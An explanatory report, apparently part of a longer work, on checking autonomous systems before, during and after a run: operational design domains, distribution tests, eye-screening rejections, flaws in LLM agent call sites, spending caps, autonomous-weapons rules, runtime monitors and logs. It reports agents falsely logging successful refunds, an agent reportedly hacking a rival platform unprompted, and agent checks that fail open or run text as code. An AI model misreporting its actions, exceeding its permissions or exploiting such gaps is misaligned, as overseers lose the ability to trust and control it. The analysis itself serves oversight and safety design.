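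The cautious version is right. If people have agreed that certain requirements count as fairness in a given context, a system that meets them is fair in the agreed sense, but the agreement itself may still be a bad one. In the hen house example, the required 450 square centimetres is about three-quarters of a sheet of A4 paper, so a farmer can meet the requirement exactly and still keep hens in conditions that many people would call cruel. When somebody at Van de Poel's lecture asked whether designers who care about animal welfare should be designing battery cages at all, he acknowledged that the question matters morally but said that his method doesn't cover it.

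A system can meet even a well-chosen requirement without serving the value behind it. Engineers developed more efficient light bulbs to improve sustainability, but people started to use more lamps in more places, and the expected benefit did not appear. Each bulb met its requirement, but sustainability depended on how people used the bulbs, which no test of a single bulb could measure.

McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues present *CAVA*, a method for modelling values in an autonomous agent's decisions. They treat values as abstract and impossible to measure, and link them to observable "features" that stand in for them in a particular context. In their example, a garden sprinkler should keep the garden watered without wasting water, and the features are whether the garden has been watered and how much water the sprinkler used. No setting is best on both, so the designers must also rank the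 two values, and the ranking can change with the context. During a drought, saving water might rank above watering the garden, so a log that shows a dry garden could count as a success instead of a failure.

Aler Tubella and colleagues argue that because a bank's norms are explicitly tied to a particular view of fairness, customers and regulators know what the bank means by the word and can decide how far to trust the system. The researchers don't claim to have found the right interpretation of fairness, and customers and regulators can test the same system against a different one. This is an advantage over a bank that only promises to be fair. Explicit norms also help people locate a disagreement. Two critics of the mortgage system may find that they share a view of fairness and differ only over whether the limit should be 30% or 35%.

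However, the people affected by an explicit interpretation can dispute it only if they can see it and have some way to challenge it. For the airline, Aler Tubella and colleagues propose a negotiation stage in which the company discusses its norms with its staff and, where possible, with users and regulators. They particularly want the regulator's approval, because the company could then answer a complaint by showing that it had followed the norms. Complaints would be settled faster, but a passenger who accepts that the airline followed the norms and considers the 30% band too generous would have little chance to object, since they would be disputing the regulator's approval rather than the fare.

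## Criteria checked before the system runs

Once an organisation has norms for a system's inputs, somebody has to use them to decide whether each run may start. The decision depends on the surroundings, the data, the task and the authorisation. For the drone and the refund agent, the criteria might look like this:

| What the criterion covers | Surveillance drone | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Surroundings | The weather suits the mission | The payment service is working |
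| Data | The map covers the whole area and is up to date | The customer's order record is complete and readable |
| Task | The mission is to photograph roads, and the drone carries only a camera | The agent may issue refunds but cannot change prices |
| Authorisation | An officer has approved the mission | The shop's manager has agreed to let the agent handle refunds |

An order record can fail a criterion because it has gaps or is in a format that the agent cannot read. A complete, readable record can also fail if it is unlike any record on which the developers tested the agent. For example, an agent that has only dealt with households could mishandle a business's return of 4,000 items at once, even if every field in the record is correct.

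Criteria on the task limit the damage a run can do. For example, an agent that only tells customers whether they qualify for a refund doesn't need the power to pay one. If the operator removes that power before launch, nobody has to trust the agent not to use it.

Authorisation depends on a person's decision, which is only as good as the other checks behind it, because an officer's approval doesn't change operating conditions such as fog.

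### The operational design domain

Makers of automated vehicles gather many of these criteria into an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions under which they intend a vehicle to drive itself. It can include places, road types, times of day, weather and speeds. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* (2025) lists the domains that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had approved for three companies with permission to deploy vehicles on public roads:

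| Company | Places | Hours | Weather | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercedes-Benz | Freeways and highways in four urban areas, and two interstates | Daytime | No flooded highways, snowstorms, or heavy smoke, dust or fog | 40 mph |
| Nuro | Two counties | Any time | Dry or wet roads, light rain, light to moderate fog | 25–35 mph |
| Waymo | Parts of the Bay Area and Los Angeles County | Any time | All rain, fog and other conditions | All speeds |

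Waymo's entry excludes no weather conditions, so an operator has nothing to compare with the forecast. In Meyer's terms, Waymo has accepted a weaker precondition, and its cars have to cope with whatever weather they meet. Nuro's entry sets a limit, but whoever applies it must decide when moderate fog becomes heavy. A minimum visibility in metres would be easier to check.

California adopted new autonomous vehicle rules on 28 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles adopted autonomous vehicle regulations*. Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, a manufacturer applying for a deployment permit must identify the operational design domain and certify that it has designed its vehicles to be incapable of driving themselves outside that domain. The application must also list restricted conditions, such as bad weather, and describe how the vehicle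 recognises weather in which it should stop safely.

A drone operator can skip an item on a checklist, but a limit built into a vehicle's design doesn't depend on anyone's memory. Built-in limits work well for restricting where a car drives, because the car can compare its position with a map. A limit on driving in fog is harder to enforce, because the car may have to recognise fog with sensors that the fog impairs.

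The rules make it harder to widen a domain than to narrow it. A manufacturer that wants to add an area or road type, or drop a restricted condition, must apply again and wait for approval. For most cars, it must first drive at least 25,000 test miles across the intended domain. It must also describe an updated safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is safe enough. The DMV can restrict the area, road types, weather or hours, and can do so immediately if it finds an imminent hazard.

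A manufacturer needs new approval for a higher top speed only if the increase is more than 15 mph. A company with permission for 35 mph could therefore go to 50 mph without triggering this requirement.

### Inputs the system has not met before

A list of conditions covers only what its writers thought of. An automatic test can catch some of what they missed by comparing each new input with examples from the system's training data and rejecting inputs that differ too much.

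Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) warn in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* that neural networks can give wrong answers with high confidence, so their raw confidence scores are a poor guide to their mistakes. This is a reason not to rely on the system to report when it is unsure, even if that might seem simpler.

Suppose that a system reads photographs, and that the test measures only the brightness *b* and sharpness *s* of each one. In the known photographs, brightness averages 100 with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10. Sharpness averages 50 with a standard deviation of 5. The distance of a new photograph from the known ones is then

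*d* = √[((*b* − 100)/10)² + ((*s* − 50)/5)²]

A photograph with brightness 120 and sharpness 45 is two standard deviations from the average in brightness and one in sharpness, so *d* is about 2.2. A photograph with brightness 70 and sharpness 40 is three standard deviations away in brightness and two in sharpness, so *d* is about 3.6. With a threshold of 3, the test accepts the first photograph and rejects the second.

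Practical tests use many more features and allow for features that vary together. Some also use a network's internal representation of the input, so they can't be used on a black box, unlike the test above, which needs only the photographs.

To see where the threshold should be, suppose that 1,000 photographs arrive, 900 good ones that the system would read correctly and 100 bad ones that it would read wrongly. For simplicity, assume that both features follow independent bell curves. The good photographs vary as much as the known ones, and the bad ones vary three times as widely around the same averages. The share of photographs beyond a threshold *t* is then e^(−*t*²/2) for the good ones and e^(−*t*²/18) for the bad ones.

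| Threshold | Good photographs refused (of 900) | Bad photographs admitted (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 546 | 5 |
| 2 | 122 | 20 |
| 3 | 10 | 39 |

Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 rejects another 19 bad photographs but also another 112 good ones. This is worthwhile if a wrong reading is more than about six times as harmful as a needless rejection. Lowering it again to 1 rejects 15 more bad photographs and 424 more good ones, so a wrong reading would have to be nearly 30 times as harmful.

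No threshold removes both errors, because some bad photographs look ordinary. Ferreira and colleagues point out that unfamiliar inputs can be safe and familiar ones dangerous. They would therefore judge a test by how many of the system's mistakes it catches, rather than by how well it detects unfamiliar data.

Some of the examples would easily pass a test of brightness and sharpness. A dog may cross the road in front of a system that has no category for dogs, or a truck may be lying on its side. An attacker may paint black lines on the road so that the system mistakes them for lane markings. A simple test has a better chance of detecting fog or a failing camera, because these change the whole picture.

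### Refusals in eye clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Several AI systems screen for it in photographs of the back of the eye, and many of them reject poor-quality photographs.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied one such system by observing and interviewing nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand. Its developers had trained it on high-quality scans and set it to reject any image below a certain standard. The nurses were scanning dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, according to the technology news site Fudzilla.

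*Customizing AI-based screening with real-world data* (Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues, 2025) compared two systems on 1,716 patients at a German diabetes centre, where staff photographed patients' eyes without using drops to widen the pupils. One system, IDx-DR, rejected the images of 438 patients (25.5%) because the image quality was too low. Another 133 patients lacked the photographs it needs, so only two-thirds of the patients got a result.

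IDx-DR detected 90% of the patients with more than mild retinopathy who had a result, but only 53% of all patients with more than mild retinopathy, including those without a result. A clinic that saw only the first figure would greatly overestimate how many cases the system would detect.

The clinic can still get the refused patients diagnosed by sending them to an ophthalmologist. Poschkamp and colleagues calculated that IDx-DR would then miss two severe cases, and 900 patients would need an examination, 48% fewer than if everybody had one. However, 571 of those 900 would go because the system had given no result, and only 329 because it had found something. A later Thai trial, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, also made an ungradable image a reason for referral.

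The second system, RetCAD, gives every image a quality score from 0 to 100. It marks those below 25 as unsuitable but still estimates how severe the disease is. At the manufacturer's settings, only 369 patients would need an examination, but the system would miss 13 severe cases. The researchers then lowered the severity score at which RetCAD refers a patient. With this change, it would miss two severe cases, the same number as IDx-DR, and 766 patients would need an examination instead of 900.

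This suggests that accepting poor images and referring patients more readily can work better than refusing the images. However, the comparison is biased in RetCAD's favor, because the researchers chose its new referral threshold using the same patients they tested it on.

It is unclear how many of the photographs that IDx-DR rejected were usable. An ophthalmologist working from the photographs could assess 1,217 patients, only 72 more than IDx-DR, so many of the rejected images were probably poor by human standards too. *Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2025), a review of systems in clinical use, describes a study with clearer evidence of needless refusals. The AI classed 36% of images as ungradable and the ophthalmologist only 16%, so at least a fifth of all the images were good enough for the specialist but not for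 the AI.

A quality check can also accept images it should reject. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) describes a health centre in India where human graders found 50 of 686 eyes ungradable, but the AI rejected only four. Cataracts clouded 21 of the 50, and the AI rejected none of those. RetCAD's quality cut-off of 25 may also be too low. Images that an ophthalmologist called uninterpretable scored 32 on average, so a typical one would pass.

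Moving the cut-off reduces one type of error but increases the other, whereas better photographs can reduce both. *Artificial Intelligence in Ophthalmology* (2025), a review, reports that real-time feedback reduced the share of ungradable images in Thailand's national screening programme. A nurse who learns immediately that a photograph has failed can take another before the patient leaves.

### Conditions around a call to a language model

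Most AI agents are ordinary programs that send requests to a language model at certain points and act on the replies. In *When Code Becomes an LLM Call*, Weng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 496 of these points ("call sites") in 40 popular open-source agents. The agents' tasks include writing software, operating web browsers, doing research and trading shares. Each call resembles a small run, with conditions that should hold before and after it.

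Weng and colleagues sort these conditions by when they apply. Some must hold before the call, some belong in the request to the model, and some restrict which replies the program accepts. Each condition also has one of three levels of protection: the program can instruct the model to comply, check compliance in code, or withhold the ability to break the condition. An instruction fails whenever the model makes a mistake or malicious text overrides it, while a code check fails only if it has a bug. If the program withholds a tool for deleting files, the model cannot misuse it.

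To find missing conditions, the researchers needed a standard independent of the code. One AI agent described what each call had to achieve, leaving out how the program checked it. A second agent, which never saw the code, used this description to work out which conditions the call needed. For each condition, it had to give a concrete example of a failure that would occur without it. A third agent listed the conditions already in the code, and a fourth compared the two lists. Three of the researchers reviewed the results, making a total of 17,428 judgements.

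| When the condition applies | Example | Existing conditions that the program enforces | Needed conditions not fully met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | The program knows which share to analyse | 99% | 62% |
| In the request | The model should name at most eight market indicators | 33% | 47% |
| After the call | The model chose a tool that the program had offered | At least 97% | 72% |

Developers enforce nearly all the preconditions and postconditions they write for a call, but these are often not the conditions the call needs. 63% of the needed conditions were not fully checked. In most of these cases, the program checked the right property, but only for some values or on some code paths.

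At 82% of call sites, the code contains checks both before and after the call, but only 5.3% of sites meet every condition they need. The second figure is a strict measure, since a call that needs four conditions and has a 37% chance of meeting each one will meet all four only about 2% of the time. Analysts also had to reconstruct which conditions were needed, and others might have chosen somewhat different ones. Even so, counting checks is a poor way to judge whether an agent is safe to launch.

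The most common fault before the call was that the program failed to check its inputs properly. Weng and colleagues found 330 such faults in 34 of the 40 agents. In another 90 cases, the model had more power than its task required. For example, the planning component of the agent OpenManus can also delete plans. When a condition required withholding an ability entirely, developers had done so only 25% of the time.

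Some checks look sound but give approval whenever they don't detect a rejection. STORM, a program that writes research articles, asks a model whether a user's topic is appropriate and rejects the topic only if the reply starts with "No", so a reply that starts with a lower-case "no" approves it. Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, has an optional check in which a model checks whether an action complies with a security policy. If the model's reply is empty or unreadable, or the request fails, the program allows the action, which engineers call failing open.

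After the call, programs tended to check the form of a reply more than its meaning. In all five test runs, the assistant JARVIS picked a tool that the program had not offered. The coding agent Codewhale runs part of a reply as code if the reply contains a certain marker, without checking whether anyone approved the code. In one test, the model refused a malicious request but mentioned the marker in its explanation, and Codewhale ran two fragments of the explanation as code.

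These faults matter because 48% of the outputs either determine what the program does next or run as code, and in 73% of those cases no person sees the output before it takes effect. However, the researchers judged that an attacker or a model error could exploit only 290 of the 1,697 gaps, and the missing condition itself was part of the problem in 114. These came down to 60 distinct weaknesses, and the researchers triggered 38 of them. They wrote a patch for each. Every patch stopped the original attack, but only 23 closed the weakness completely.

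Only seven of the 330 unchecked inputs were exploitable, but this count may understate how much input criteria matter for agents, because the researchers were looking for security failures and excluded gaps that only made results worse. For example, if a refund agent works from an outdated limit, customers may get the wrong amount even when no one attacks the system.

How a program responds to a failed check matters as much as the check. *A DbC Inspired Neurosymbolic Layer for Trustworthy Agent Design* (Leoveanu-Condrei, 2025) describes software that puts a contract around every call to a language model. If an input fails a precondition, the software can use a model to repair it, for instance by filling an empty field with a default value. If the repair fails, the program continues and returns either an unverified result or a safe default.

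This keeps the service available, but the precondition no longer decides whether the run may start. The repairs are also risky, because if the refund limit is missing and a model fills in a plausible 500 dollars, the input passes the check even though nobody knows the real limit.

### Conditions that people miss, outlive or waive

People who write input criteria tend to list the conditions they have seen vary. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector trained on summer images and then used on people in winter clothes. An operational design domain might include cold, clear days without anyone having considered clothing as a condition. Weng and colleagues used a method that partly addresses this problem, listing the ways a run could fail and then asking what would have to be true beforehand to prevent each one, but it only covers failures that somebody has imagined.

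A criterion can also be met at launch but not an hour later. California's robotaxi rules account for this by giving the manufacturer two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area after an emergency official declares it off limits. An operator can't redirect a drone that is out of contact, so the check before launch has to cover the whole flight. If the forecast is reliable for two hours and the flight takes three, the weather criterion should fail even if the sky is clear at launch. For changes that nobody can forecast, the drone needs limits that apply during the flight.

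Finally, people may waive a criterion because it gets in the way. A nurse with a full waiting room has a reason to accept a blurred photograph, and a system like RetCAD makes this easy because it gives a severity score even for images it marks as unsuitable. California's rules guard against this by requiring manufacturers, who feel the pressure most, to get the DMV's approval before dropping a restricted condition.

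Pressure from commenters also led the California DMV to drop a proposal that makers of self-driving trucks submit every route they intended to use. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, commenters objected that the lists would be burdensome to maintain as fleets grew. The trucks must still stay off local roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, unless the road is on a direct route between places such as depots and fuelling stations. Manufacturers must also still send local authorities a list of the public roads their vehicles will use once deployed. But the DMV cannot count on knowing every route before a truck sets out, and plans to rely more on operating data and on questions to manufacturers after incidents.

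## Limits and records for the time when nobody can intervene

A drone flying out of contact, or a refund agent working overnight while the staff who could stop it are asleep, may do some permanent harm. A shop can ask customers to return an overpayment, although some will have spent it, but it has no way to take back an address that the agent has sent to a stranger.

The size of an action is a poor guide to whether anyone can reverse it. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of AI agents, Zhu and Cai (2026) note that a vast generated landscape may run inside a simulator that people can reset, while a short request to a live bank or hospital system may be hard to undo. They also warn against reading too much into an agent's skill. One common measure of skill is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system completes in half of its attempts. An agent that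 scores ten hours fails half of its ten-hour tasks, so the score doesn't show how long people can safely leave it alone.

### Capping what one run can do

Suppose the refund agent can pay one refund of up to $200 every five seconds, and nobody checks its work between 6 p.m. and 8 a.m. In those 14 hours it could make 10,080 payments, worth up to about $2 million in total, without breaking the limit on a single refund.

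A cap on the total closes this gap. If *r* is the number of payments per minute, *L* the limit on each payment, *T* the minutes until somebody can stop the agent and *B* the cap on the whole run, then

maximum loss = the smaller of *B* and *r* × *L* × *T*

A cap of 5,000 dollars limits the shop's loss to that amount, however long the night. Without a cap, somebody would have to check on the agent about every two minutes to keep the loss that low. But the cap can also delay honest refunds. If these normally come to 2,400 dollars a night, the agent has room for twice that, but after a faulty batch of kettles it will reach the cap and stop early, and customers will have to wait.

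The cap works only if something other than the agent enforces it, such as a payment service that declines further requests once the cap is reached. The agent's permissions should also end with the run, because an agent that keeps its access to the payment service can keep spending after the run that justified that access. Zhu and Cai treat whether credentials persist between tasks as a separate question from whether an agent remembers anything.

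A drone's battery can limit how far it flies. At 20 metres per second in still air, a drone can fly 36 kilometres on 30 minutes of power and 12 kilometres on 10 minutes. A software boundary is more precise, but it fails if the drone's position estimate is wrong, whereas an empty battery stops the drone regardless of that estimate.

### Choosing a fallback

When a run reaches a limit, the system needs something safe to do next. Many drones return to base when they lose their radio link. A drone that flies without a link on purpose can't use that trigger, so its operator has to pick another, such as elapsed time, low battery or loss of a reliable position.

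The fallback needs checking before launch as much as the mission does. A straight line home may cross a restricted zone that the planned route avoided. A drone that has lost its position can't find its base, so it may do better to land where it is, unless it is above a road or enemy troops. The refund agent can stop and leave the remaining requests for the morning, but if it stops after paying a customer and before marking the order as refunded, the next run may pay that customer again.

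### Limits on autonomous weapons

US military policy sets limits of this kind. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires enough testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will complete its engagements within a timeframe and geographic area that match the commander's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or get further input from its operator before continuing, so a weapon that is out of contact must end the engagement.

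Scharre (2023), a defence analyst, compared this wording with the previous version. The older version limited only time, and the new one also limits area. But the older version said that testing would "ensure" these results, which is a stronger requirement than sufficient confidence.

Three senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The main exceptions are operator-supervised weapons that defend a base or vehicle against incoming objects such as missiles. The officials approve a kind of weapon rather than each launch, but they must review the weapon again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely enemy countermeasures change substantially. The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so a surveillance drone like the one Verdiesen and colleagues modelled would not need this review.

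This version may not last much longer. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a Xinhua article relaying Washington Post reporting, states that in June 2026 President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, and that the government had not published one by late September.

States have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with separate protocols on particular arms. *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the treaty's expert group, the GGE on LAWS, defines such a weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by a human operator. A weapon can still meet this definition if an operator set the target's parameters beforehand.

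The draft's measures suit a weapon that nobody can communicate with. The draft says states should limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without a human, for example by learning while it operates. People should be able to deactivate it in time, "and/or" it should be able to deactivate or destroy itself. The "and/or" lets a weapon without a radio link comply through the second measure, which is the only one it can meet.

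A limit on target types is harder to keep than a limit on time, because a target's status can change while the weapon is in flight. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) proposes restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature and banning autonomous weapons that target people directly. A tank is military by nature, but a school where soldiers have set up a command post is a military target only because of its use, and the soldiers may leave after the weapon is launched. Under the ICRC's proposed rule, an operator could not put the school on the target list.

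The expert group agreed on a final text in early September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries backed it. The text was weaker than many of them had wanted. On the last day of talks, according to 谭, the United States and Russia pushed to remove requirements that weapons work predictably and reliably, that users consider ethics, and that a human review AI-identified targets before a strike. Each country brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits.

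In November, the CCW's Seventh Review Conference considered the result but did not authorise treaty negotiations, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). It gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument, and left open whether that will be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that at about two in the morning the proposal was still to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both phrases had been removed because Russia would not accept them. The conference decides by consensus, so one state can block a text.

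The states disagree mainly about whether existing law already covers these weapons. Russia's delegate said in September that it does, that the weapons could even reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own form of human control, according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the call for a binding protocol, and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating one. Austria's delegate warned in September that another mandate only to discuss the subject would settle nothing. China and the United Kingdom wanted a new mandate that every party could accept. Turkey's delegate joined the September consensus on the understanding that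 the text created no new legal obligations, according to another United Nations transcript.

The Swiss president of the conference called the outcome a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted it. Until the group finishes, a commander who launches a weapon beyond radio range must follow the general law of war and any limits their own country has set.

### A monitor that travels with the system

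Limits set before launch can't account for what the system meets on the way. One alternative is a second onboard program that checks every command before the vehicle carries it out. In an older design called Simplex, this program switches control from an advanced but unproven controller to a simple backup that engineers have proved safe in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes the need for that proof and treats both controllers as black boxes.

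At each step, the untrusted controller proposes a command. The backup controller works out a plan for reaching safety from wherever that command would leave the vehicle. A decision module predicts what would happen if the vehicle carried out the command and then followed the plan. If the predicted behavior meets the safety rule, the vehicle carries out the command and the module stores the plan. If not, the module discards both, and the vehicle begins the plan stored at the previous step.

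Take a drone that flies towards a restricted zone at 20 metres per second, with a check every second. Its backup plan is to brake at 4 metres per second squared and hover. From that speed it needs 20² / (2 × 4) = 50 metres to stop. The untrusted controller keeps proposing to fly straight on:

| Distance to the zone now | Distance after the proposed command | Room needed to stop | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
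| 120 m | 100 m | 50 m | Accept |
| 100 m | 80 m | 50 m | Accept |
| 80 m | 60 m | 50 m | Accept |
| 60 m | 40 m | 50 m | Reject and brake |

At the last step, the drone follows the plan the module approved one second earlier and stops 10 metres short of the zone. If the untrusted controller later proposes turning away, and the backup controller supplies a safe plan to go with that proposal, the module can return control to the untrusted controller.

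The safety proof follows the same pattern. The vehicle starts with a stored safe plan. Each accepted command comes with a new safe plan, and each rejected one leaves the old plan in force, so the vehicle always has one. A faulty backup controller can't break this guarantee, because the module rejects any unsafe plan it produces. The vehicle merely becomes more cautious than necessary.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The most important is that the module has the vehicle's correct position. The module also needs a model of the vehicle's motion that is accurate or has known error bounds, and it must finish each prediction before the next command is due. Strong wind could lengthen the braking distance beyond what the model allows for. The plan must also end somewhere the vehicle can stay safely. Hovering meets this condition only until the battery runs low, and an aeroplane that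 cannot hover needs a clear circuit to fly.

Mehmood and colleagues tested the design in two simulated case studies. In one, a controller that plans ahead by optimisation moved a group of robots that had to avoid colliding. In the other, neural networks steered groups of F-16 aircraft away from each other. In both, the controllers sometimes issued unsafe commands, and the runtime checks kept the vehicles safe. The results date from the early 2020s and concern motion, where physics makes the next few seconds fairly predictable.

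Predicting the effects of a software agent's action is often harder. The live checker of Xiao and colleagues (2026) is a partial solution for language-model agents, blocking actions that break a contract. Blocking works well enough for a refund, which can wait until morning, but stopping an agent halfway through moving a customer database may do more damage than letting it finish.

### What the log has to contain

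A monitor can prevent some breaches, but overseers still need a record of what happened. For an agent, Zhu and Cai's description of the system is a useful guide to what belongs in it. They define the system as

*S* = (*M*, *H*, *E*, *U*)

where *M* is the model, *H* the software around it (its instructions, tools, memory and retry rules), *E* the environment in which it acts, and *U* the person or institution that gave it the task. A change to the tools can alter what an agent does even if the model stays the same, so a log that names only the model leaves out a possible cause.

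| What to record | Surveillance drone | Refund agent | What an overseer cannot tell without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The map, forecast and zone boundaries | The order record and the limit that the policy service supplied | Whether the contract's assumption held |
| Versions | Flight software and map edition | Model, instructions, tools and policy text | Whether two runs involved the same system |
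| Actions | Positions, and any switch to the backup plan | Each request to the payment service and the reply | Whether the system kept its guarantee |
| Times | The time of each position | The time of each request and each change of limit | Which rule applied at that moment |
| The operator's steps | Checks done, checks skipped, and who approved the flight | Who launched the agent, with which permissions | Who should answer for a fault |

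Systems record the first four rows more or less automatically. The last row depends on people writing down what they did and what they left out as they work. An operator who fills in the checklist after a bad flight has an obvious reason to say they did every check, even if they skipped some.

Road vehicles have carried recorders for years, but most of them serve crash investigators. An event data recorder stores measurements such as speed and braking from the moments around a crash. In December 2024 the US road safety regulator adopted a rule that extends the recording before the crash from 5 seconds at two readings per second to 20 seconds at ten per second. California's vehicle code requires autonomous vehicles to keep sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, in a form that nobody can overwrite.

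A recorder triggered only by a crash is of little use for checking compliance with norms. A robotaxi that drives through fog too heavy for its operational design domain and arrives unharmed has broken a norm but leaves no crash record. UN Regulation No. 157, which has covered automated lane-keeping systems since 2021, instead requires a recorder that stores a time stamp whenever the system switches on or off, signals the driver to take over, or starts an emergency manoeuvre. These records help establish whether the human or the system was driving, but not what the system had detected on the road.

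The logs of AI agents vary more, because they depend on how the agent acts. If the agent sends a structured request, the receiving service can check who sent it, record the operation and its details, and return the result in a fixed form. A log entry such as "Refund 150 dollars on order 8841" needs no interpretation. Agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard can leave much less informative logs. A click at a certain point on the screen can't be interpreted later unless the log also includes a picture of the screen at that moment.

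Agents also pass work to one another. Zhu and Cai find that the open protocols Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent make it easier to connect tools and agents but do not establish that the delegation is trustworthy. If the shop's agent asks a courier company's agent to confirm a return, the shop's log may show only the answer. After reviewing evidence up to August 2026, they conclude that the evidence that agents have gained more means of acting is stronger than the evidence that people can verify what the agents did.

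### When the log is wrong

The drone's norm check compares recorded positions with boundaries on a map. Suppose an enemy transmits false satellite signals that shift the drone's calculated position by 400 metres. The drone corrects its course based on the false position, so its log shows it on the planned route, 300 metres outside a restricted zone, when it is actually 100 metres inside. The norm check and the path check both pass, because the drone recorded the same false positions it steered by.

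Jamming drowns out the satellite signal instead of faking it, so it tends to leave a gap in the record and is easier to notice. The overseer should then mark the system's position during the gap as unknown. Software that fills the gap with a straight line between the positions on either side would make the system appear to have stayed within its limits, even though there is no record of where it went.

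This is a particular problem for the norm that requires the drone to avoid the electronic warfare threat. The drone's position data are good outside the threat area but may be false inside it, so the log is least reliable when the drone has broken the norm, which is the case the check is meant to catch.

A second source of position data can expose the fault if the same interference doesn't affect that source. The drone's motion sensors measure acceleration without any outside signal, a ground radar may have tracked the drone, and its photographs can show whether it passed over the road it was meant to inspect. Comparing sources works best on sudden errors. An attacker who shifts the reported position by 1 metre every second produces the same 400-metre error in under seven minutes, and the gradual discrepancy may look like ordinary wind or sensor drift.

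An inaccurate clock can hide a violation. Suppose the shop lowers its refund limit at noon, and at 12:01 the agent pays a refund that only the old limit allowed. The agent has broken the new rule, but if the clock is two minutes slow, the log records the payment at 11:59 and the agent appears to have complied.

An agent can also log something that did not happen, such as a refund when the payment service returned an error. Zhu and Cai therefore want people to verify success against the state of the outside world instead of asking the model whether it succeeded. For the shop, that means comparing the log with the bank statement. The agent's explanation of its reasons deserves even less weight. Reed, Austria and colleagues note in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) that a language model will give a plausible account of its reasoning on request, but the account has no necessary connection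 with the truth.

It also helps if the agent can't edit its own log. If a payment service also records the agent's transactions, the overseer has a second copy, provided the agent doesn't have permission to edit that one too.

### Whether afterwards is too late

Reed and colleagues make a more basic objection to supervising autonomous AI from its records. They studied UK regulation of online platforms, data protection and financial services, along with the EU's AI Act, and found that all four rely on a similar cycle of identifying risks, putting safeguards in place, monitoring for failure and then improving the safeguards. They argue that looking back at what happened is no longer an effective way to manage risk when an AI system acts autonomously, and that regulation has to become active instead of reactive.

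Reed and colleagues argue that people may not be able to foresee what an agent will do. An agent may recruit other agents and change its behaviour as it works. They cite a newspaper report from July 2026 that an OpenAI agent had hacked a rival platform by itself. The firm using an agent may also know little about weaknesses that the agent's developer or an intermediary built in. If nobody could have foreseen an action, no input criterion will have ruled it out, and a review will find it only after the harm. On this view, a person or system has to monitor the agent while it can still be stopped.

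This is a strong argument for most software agents. They run on networked computers, so a shop that leaves its refund agent unobserved until morning has usually chosen to do so. But even with a connection, a person may not react in time. An agent that pays a refund every five seconds will pay 24 more in the two minutes a member of staff takes to read an alert and work out what it means. Live observation at that speed has to be partly automatic, with software stopping the agent and a person mostly deciding what happens next.

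A drone beyond radio contact can't meet the demand in the same way. Its operator can decline to launch it, which is the right choice if a single failure would be intolerable. Otherwise an onboard monitor, like the one in Black-Box Simplex, has to observe the drone. Some drones may be able to send their position even when they can't receive commands. The operator could then warn other aircraft, and part of the record would survive a crash.

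Fixed limits also address part of the objection about foresight. The shop doesn't have to predict why its agent might overpay, because the 5,000-dollar cap applies whatever the reason. A cap works when harm builds up with a quantity such as money, distance or the number of engagements, but not when a single action can do the damage. A spending cap doesn't prevent an agent from sending a customer's file to the wrong person, so if nobody will be watching, the operator should launch the agent without access to files the task doesn't require.

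## Checking outputs after the run

After a run, somebody has to compare the results and the log with the norms. The easiest norms to check limit a recorded value, such as the size of a refund or the drone's position. These checks either pass or fail, and everybody who runs the same check on the same log gets the same answer.

A direct test fails when the norm concerns something the log doesn't contain. Suppose the shop gives refunds only for kettles that arrived damaged. The log records that the customer ticked a box marked "damaged", but not what the kettle looked like. A program can only test for the tick, so a refund to a customer who lied will pass.

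### Answers that are easier to check than to find

Sometimes the task is to find an answer that nobody knows, so there is no limit to compare the result with. But checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Suppose a customer pays a wholesaler $1,515 without saying which invoices the payment covers. The customer has six open invoices, for $120, $310, $475, $560, $645 and $890. An agent reports that the payment covers the invoices for $310, $560 and $645. To check this, a program only has to confirm that all three are open and that they add up to $1,515. To find the answer, the agent may have had to try up to 63 combinations. With 40 open invoices there would be more than a trillion combinations, but adding up the invoices in the agent's answer would still be quick.

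Computer scientists call this method "program checking." A small, simple program tests each answer as it arrives, so nobody has to prove that the system is right in general. The method suits black boxes well because the check needs only the question and the answer.

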